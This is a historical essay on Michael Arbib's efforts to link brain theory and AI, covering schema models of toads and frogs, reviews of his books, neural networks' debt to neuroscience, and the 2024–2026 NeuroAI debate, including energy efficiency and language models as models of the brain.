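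In a hybrid model, AI helps brain theory by supplying a program to stand in for parts of the brain that the neural model leaves out. A simulated hippocampus on its own produces patterns of firing but no behaviour. Adding even a crude simulated cortex is enough to turn those patterns into behaviour that a modeller can compare with an animal's. However, the model's success or failure may be due to the program rather than the neural part. If Kilmer's simulated animal behaved wrongly, the fault could lie in the hippocampus, in the cortex, or in the rules for translating between firing patterns and the program's symbols. A hybrid tests the neural part well only if the result holds when the modeller varies the program.

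AI was also to help build the neural models. The group's language for describing neural networks, CORETEX (a merger of "core" and "cortex"), would at first use no AI. Later, AI programs would search for networks that fit the laboratory evidence. They would borrow methods from the scene-analysis project, which fitted hypotheses about objects to a picture much as these programs would fit hypotheses about wiring to the data. If modellers wrote their networks in CORETEX, a program could also search a library of existing models for the one that best produced a desired behaviour. Eventually, the group wanted to connect this system to the laboratory computer so that researchers could build models while an experiment was still running.

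Less of the planned help went from brain theory to AI. The main contribution was to be an AI language for parallel activity, tentatively called SAILOWAY, which Arbib was helping to design. It was modelled on the simultaneous activity of many brain regions and would be able to call on networks written in CORETEX. The scene-analysis program also needed parallelism, and the planners expected that even a design on paper would benefit AI researchers elsewhere. Building the language would require new funding for programmers and access to a larger computer. Kilmer's work on learning procedures also drew on biology, but on studies of animal behaviour rather than of neurons.

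In 1993 Arbib still held that any model of a whole cognitive system had to be a hybrid, with detailed circuits for some schemas, only a probable brain region for others, and little or no neural evidence for the rest. In 2025 he compared the less detailed parts of such models to "contracts", which specify what a brain region supplies to other regions or how it uses what they supply.

### Making a schema model testable

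Schema models can freely mix levels of detail, so they risk fitting any behaviour. *Perceptual Structures and Distributed Motor Control* illustrates the problem with two programs for one pointing task. In one, six pointing schemas trigger each other in turn. In the other, a single controller repeatedly receives a new target. Both could produce the same series of movements. The chapter also reproduces records of a patient pointing with each hand after a gunshot wound had badly damaged one half of his cerebellum. Such evidence can reveal more than normal performance does.

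Arbib used the effects of brain damage to tell such models apart, with the toad as his worked example. In drastically simplified terms, a toad approaches small moving objects, which are probably food, and flees from large ones, which are probably enemies. The obvious model has one schema that triggers approach to small moving objects and another that triggers avoidance of large ones. If the small-object schema is in the tectum and the large-object schema is in the pretectum, just in front of it, a toad without a pretectum should still approach small objects but ignore large ones.

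Jörg-Peter Ewert found that toads with a damaged pretectum approached large moving objects as well as small ones. This contradicted the prediction and suggested a better model, in which the tectum's schema responds to moving objects of any size. In a healthy toad, the pretectum detects large moving objects, triggers avoidance and suppresses approach. Without the pretectum, approach is no longer suppressed, so the toad moves toward its enemies too.

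In the revised model, no region contains a schema for small moving objects. The toad recognises a fly because its tectum is active and its pretectum is not suppressing that activity. Observations of healthy toads alone would have given a modeller no reason to abandon the neater earlier model.

Arbib revised his model to fit Ewert's result, so that result can't also confirm it. The revised model does make other predictions, such as that blocking only the suppressing pathway, while leaving the pretectum otherwise intact, should give a toad facing a large object commands to approach and to flee at the same time. In 1992, Cobas and Arbib published a more elaborate version that reproduced the zones in which normal and brain-damaged animals make different prey-catching movements and made new predictions about approach and avoidance.

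The next step is to model the circuitry. Didday's row of mutually suppressing cells, for example, may describe part of how the tectum chooses prey. If such a model requires a connection that nobody has looked for, anatomists can check whether it exists.

Models of other behaviour stop earlier. A frog that sees a worm behind a fence will often go round the fence, and in 1987 Arbib and Donald House modelled this by giving every point in the frog's surroundings a preferred direction of movement. The worm adds a pull towards itself, and each fence post adds a mostly sideways push. The combined directions lead round the end of the fence. Arbib claimed only that a schema for detecting barriers could have evolved to modify an older one for approaching prey, not that a frog's brainstem performs this calculation.

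## What became of the programme, from 1976 to the NeuroAI debate

In his 1976 paper, Arbib predicted that AI would turn towards learning and cooperating units. He also extended the idea of cooperative computation to people, treating a person and a program working on the same problem as a system of cooperating parts. Engineers who wanted information to pass quickly between the two would have to understand human intelligence better, so AI researchers had a reason to study it even if they never copied it.

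The essay itself had a modest influence. Arbib cited it in his 1981 handbook chapter. In 2025 he named three sources for his schemas, which were that chapter, a 1987 article on visually guided behaviour and a 1992 encyclopedia entry, but not the essay.

The 1981 chapter, *Perceptual Structures and Distributed Motor Control*, applied ideas from both fields to movement. One of its topics was optic flow, the streaming of the image across the retina as an animal moves. Suppose a point lies a distance x to the side of the eye and z in front of it. Its image falls at ax/z on the retina, where a is a constant. If the animal moves steadily sideways at speed u and forwards at speed w, the image's position at time t is

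ξ(t) = a(x₀ − ut)/(z₀ − wt)

where x₀ and z₀ are the starting distances. The images of all stationary points stream away from a single place on the retina, at au/w, which marks the direction of travel. A little algebra then gives a useful result:

(image's distance from that place) ÷ (image's speed away from it) = z/w

The right-hand side is the time until the animal draws level with the point. If the image is 3 millimetres from the centre of the flow and moving away at 1 millimetre a second, the animal has 3 seconds to dodge. It doesn't need to know what the object is, how big it is or how far away. A brain could also make this calculation for every part of the image at once.

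### *The Metaphorical Brain 2* and its reviewer

Arbib's 1989 book, *The Metaphorical Brain 2*, was a radical revision of the 1972 one. Like the 1981 chapter, it linked schemas into programs for movement, and it also proposed "virtual fingers" to explain how a person picks up a mug. The plan for the movement refers to a virtual finger that goes through the handle, and a separate process selects which real fingers to use, depending on the mug. The same separation of plan from execution helps explain why people who write their names on a wall with a brush tied to a long pole still produce something like their own handwriting.

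Barnden found the book thought-provoking but doubted that behaviour divides so neatly into schemas. The book itself contained a reason for doubt, a small network that computes "and" or "or" depending on one of its inputs. A single unit can do this. Let it fire when

x₁ + x₂ + c ≥ 2

When c is 0, the unit fires only if x₁ and x₂ are both on, but when c is 1, either is enough. The unit has no separate parts for "and" and "or", so anyone who proposed a module for each would be wrong. Arbib had proposed three perceptual schemas for a toad hunting prey, one each for barriers, chasms and a clear path. Barnden pointed out that a single schema might produce all three behaviours and that the book gave no argument for using separate schemas, though he allowed that Arbib might be right about toads.

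Barnden also noted that Arbib had no formal definition of a schema. Arbib defended this by saying that computer scientists get by with an equally loose notion of a program. The comparison is partly fair, but a programmer eventually writes in a particular language with exact rules. In 1989 Lyons and Arbib published a formal model for sensor-guided robots, which supplied such rules for one application.

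Barnden also objected to Arbib's discussion of the VISIONS system, which had missed a mailbox in a photograph and failed to recognise a white patch behind a tree as part of a house. Arbib discussed how to change the system so that it would notice them. Barnden had examined the picture closely but noticed neither until he read Arbib's discussion. If perception serves action, as Arbib maintained, a viewer with no use for the mailbox may have no reason to see it.

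Barnden considered most of his criticisms minor. The most serious, which Arbib had already conceded, was that nobody knew how neurons could run several copies of one schema. Much of the book's material on muscles and brain anatomy limited what a correct schema theory could be, but provided no evidence for Arbib's version. Arbib's 13-page response, *The metaphorical brains* (1998), appeared in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

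### Learning networks take over AI

Arbib next edited *The Handbook of Brain Theory and Neural Networks* (1995, with a second edition in 2003), which arranged hundreds of articles by specialists in alphabetical order and added "road maps" to guide readers through them. Its title paired brain theory with neural networks, whereas the 1975 paper's title had paired it with artificial intelligence.

Neural networks revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight contributed to it. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network to read handwritten digits. As computers became more powerful and datasets larger, descendants of that network came to dominate computer vision.

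Researchers disagree about how much of this success AI owed to neuroscience. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, credits breakthroughs in neuroscience with enabling a large part of it. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, argued that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas had mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

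LeCun's design, the convolutional network, is the best test because it has the clearest biological ancestry. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in a particular small region of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this principle in 1980, but he made all the detectors in a layer identical copies, each covering a different place. As Gershman pointed out, Hubel and Wiesel's cells were far from identical. Their regions ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and differed in shape.

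The unbiological assumption that all the detectors are copies made the network much easier to train. For a picture of 256 by 256 points, with a detector at every point that looks at a patch of 5 by 5, the network must learn only 25 weights, instead of about 1.6 million if each detector has its own. The layout of small, local detectors came from neuroscience, but making them copies went against the evidence from the cat.

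Gershman's other case comes from Arbib's own department. Barto and Sutton's work on reinforcement learning led to the temporal difference method, in which a program keeps an estimate V of the future reward it can expect from each situation. After each step, it calculates an error:

error = r + γV(next situation) − V(previous situation)

Here r is any reward just received, and γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1, the program's estimate for its current situation is 0.2, and it moves without reward to one it estimates at 0.7. The error is +0.5, so the program raises its estimate for the earlier situation before any reward arrives.

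Sutton and Barto wrote about animal learning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same experiments. Only the later account used the temporal difference method, which they had developed in the meantime by clarifying the engineering problem. Gershman concluded that the animal data had been a weak source of inspiration. Evidence that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carries a similar error signal came later still. The animal data weren't enough to produce the method, but they may still have been necessary. Sutton and Barto were trying to explain how animals learn as well as to build machines that learn, and at Amherst the same people could do both.

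The link to neuroscience is weaker still for the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* emphasises that transformers lack the brain's return connections and have no internal activity that unfolds in time. Their "attention" mechanism also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons to do. By contrast, *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) compares this mechanism to the way people attend to something without moving their eyes. The similarity is mostly in the name, since the mechanism scores how relevant words are to one another and is not directed by anything like an animal's goals. Both pieces agree that AI has recently drawn less on neuroscience.

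Arbib's 1976 prediction about learning was right, but learning largely replaced hand-written representations of knowledge, whereas he had expected it to supplement them. Parallel computation also became dominant, on chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once.

The record on cooperative computation is mixed. A transformer's attention mechanism involves a kind of competition, because the words' shares of influence add up to one and a larger share for one word leaves less for the others. But it blends the words in those proportions. Two words scoring 1.0 and 0.8 would get about 55 and 45 per cent, which is more like the frog that snaps between two flies than the frog that chooses the better one. AI researchers also did not adopt Arbib's division of labour among counterparts of brain regions. They got their results by training fairly uniform networks on enormous amounts of data.

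Arbib's other forecasts were also only partly right. In 1989 he expected future computers to consist of cooperating agents, with programmers specifying small tasks that the agents would then learn to do. Systems that divide work among several language models loosely fit this description, though the models have usually learned most of what they need beforehand. He also doubted that existing learning methods could account for human learning as a whole, and thought that different domains would need different techniques. This was too pessimistic about engineering, since backpropagation now trains networks for images, speech and text. That success doesn't show that people learn in such a uniform way, and Arbib still described backpropagation as "non-biological" in 2025.

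### "Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)"

By then, work combining the two fields had a new name, NeuroAI. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* divides it into two programmes, one using AI to model intelligent behaviour and the other using neuroscience to improve AI. In October 2024 the Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. *Biological Cybernetics* published an editorial in response on what computational neuroscience could still offer AI.

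In that editorial, *Beyond the Nobel prizes*, Fellous and colleagues (2025) proposed six directions. Three were based on differences between animals and machines. Brains use very little energy. Their synapses, the connections between neurons, change on many timescales, but artificial networks usually represent each one as a single number. Emotion is part of how animals make decisions, but robot builders tend to add it as an afterthought. The other three directions were to build explainability into AI, borrow more from the brains of insects and mammals, and exploit random noise instead of suppressing it.

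Arbib agreed with some of this but objected that the editorial had left out action. He thought emotion could be irrelevant or harmful in some AI systems. On explainability and trust, he replied that "humans are neither explainable nor trustworthy". This is a good argument against the idea that copying the brain would make AI safe, but it doesn't justify accepting the same faults in a machine.

Most of Arbib's paper concerned a NeuroAI workshop that the US National Institutes of Health held on 12 and 13 November 2024. He discussed 18 talks, about half the workshop's programme, and drew three recommendations from them.

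The first was that success in fitting networks to brain data should not distract researchers from finding out how the brain works. Several speakers had proposed "digital twins", networks trained to reproduce recordings from a brain so closely that researchers could experiment on the network instead of the brain. Arbib thought this was just a new name for a computational model. He also thought it misleading to imitate a brain region's behaviour with a network whose structure is not constrained by the anatomy.

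A network trained only on the behaviour of Ewert's healthy toads could match that behaviour perfectly without any counterpart of the pretectum. Researchers could not use such a network to predict what damage to the pretectum does.

Arbib granted that researchers learn more when they also fit the network to the firing of neurons. Andreas Tolias, one of the speakers, argued that researchers can run unlimited experiments on a digital twin and study its workings with the tools they use to interpret AI. This is an advantage, because nobody can silence every neuron of a living animal in turn. But the experiments show how the twin works, so researchers must still check the important results in the animal.

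The talk that impressed Arbib most, by Doris Tsao, combined the two approaches. She had studied cells in a part of the monkey's visual cortex that responds to faces, and found that they represent a face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance. This explains the cells' activity as well as fitting it, since it identifies what the activity stands for.

Arbib wanted better ways to compare explanations and had tried to build one, the Brain Operation Database. It recorded each model's parts and connections, the principles it used and the experimental results it matched. If two models accounted for different results, a researcher could compare them and design a third that accounted for both. In 2025 Arbib wrote that the database had failed because it lacked tools that AI can now provide, and he proposed reviving it. A language model could plausibly draft many of the entries from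 published papers. The new version would complement Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how closely they match brain and behavioural data, regardless of why they match.

His second recommendation was to study the brain as a "system of systems", relating its regions to functions such as schemas. No speaker had discussed the wiring between human brain regions. Arbib cited a handbook with circuit diagrams for 50 regions and asked whether engineers would need a different chip for each or one adaptable design could serve them all. The success of uniform networks in AI favours the single design in engineering, but a brain theorist still has to explain why the cerebellum and the hippocampus have very different circuits.

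The third recommendation was to study the varied intelligence of animals as well as language and reasoning. The workshop almost ignored the control of movement. One exception was Mitra Hartmann's research on how rats sense shapes with their whiskers, which combined the whisker's mechanics with the nerves that serve it. Arbib also denied that any person has "general intelligence". He argued that individuals become good at particular things and that much human intelligence belongs to groups and to the tools and documents they share.

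### Language models as models of the brain

At the workshop, Evelina Fedorenko called large language models a new "model organism" for studying language, like the mice and flies biologists use for other questions. Animals are of little help here because they have no language. Fedorenko argued that the models perform at a human level on many language tasks, and that their internal activity resembles human brain activity when both process the same text.

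Arbib had two objections. First, he thinks we can learn something about language from animals, because he traces its origins to manual skills that humans' ancestors shared with other apes. Second, a language model produces one word (or part of a word) at a time, adds it to the text and then processes the text again. Arbib argued that the model keeps no plan for the text in working memory, although he acknowledged that it might recompute the plan at every step.

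This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier words and uses them in choosing the next, so it carries forward more than the text. In March 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had activated candidate words for the end of it. When the researchers suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line leading to a different rhyme.

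So a language model can plan, but Arbib's doubt still applies to whether it plans as a person does. He mentioned the brain's electrical responses to language, whose timing is a classic source of evidence about how people process sentences. A model could match the brain's overall activity for a sentence and still process it through a different sequence of steps from the brain's.

### The argument from energy

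The strongest current argument for borrowing from the brain is its energy efficiency. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) estimated that the human brain uses about 20 watts. They noted that energy use grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons in the chips that run most AI, but only in proportion to the number of neurons in brains. Ten times as many neurons would therefore use a hundred times as much energy on the chip but only ten times as much in the brain. One reason is that most real neurons connect to a small fraction of the others and stay silent most of the time. They also recommended winner-takes-all circuits like the one in Didday's frog model, because the losing units fall silent, which can save energy.

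However, Chiel and colleagues acknowledged that many of these mechanisms would bring little benefit on present chips, which are built for dense multiplication. AI companies would have to change the hardware as well as the programs. Gershman, who accepts that the brain is a useful guide to saving energy, once suggested that a new Harvard institute limit its computers to the wattage of a light bulb if it really wanted brain-inspired AI, but the directors did not take up the idea.

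Arbib had already questioned the usual comparison between a data centre's total energy consumption and one brain's. Because a data centre serves millions of people, he thought the relevant figure might be its consumption per user. Chiel and colleagues cited his paper for the term "NeuroAI" but did not discuss this point or his objections to fitted networks. Their co-author Fellous had also helped to organise an August 2025 workshop on the subject. The resulting report, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), described neuroscience and AI as still "only loosely inter-connected" and argued that closer ties would improve AI's scope and efficiency. A later paper of the same name (2026), adapted from the report, acknowledges help with the drafting from Claude.

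### Human–machine symbiosis

Between 1976 and 2025, Arbib grew more pessimistic about how AI would affect people. In 1976 he wrote of a "man-machine symbiosis" in which machines would augment human intelligence. In 2025 he still used the word "symbiosis", but he asked whether AI would enrich people's lives or turn more and more of them into "cogs in AI-dominated workplaces or social outcasts". He feared that people would become "increasingly disposable" and called for a "recalibration of capitalism" to protect the dignity of everyone, not just a privileged few. He did not say what that would involve, and he expected the debate to take place mostly outside *Biological Cybernetics*.
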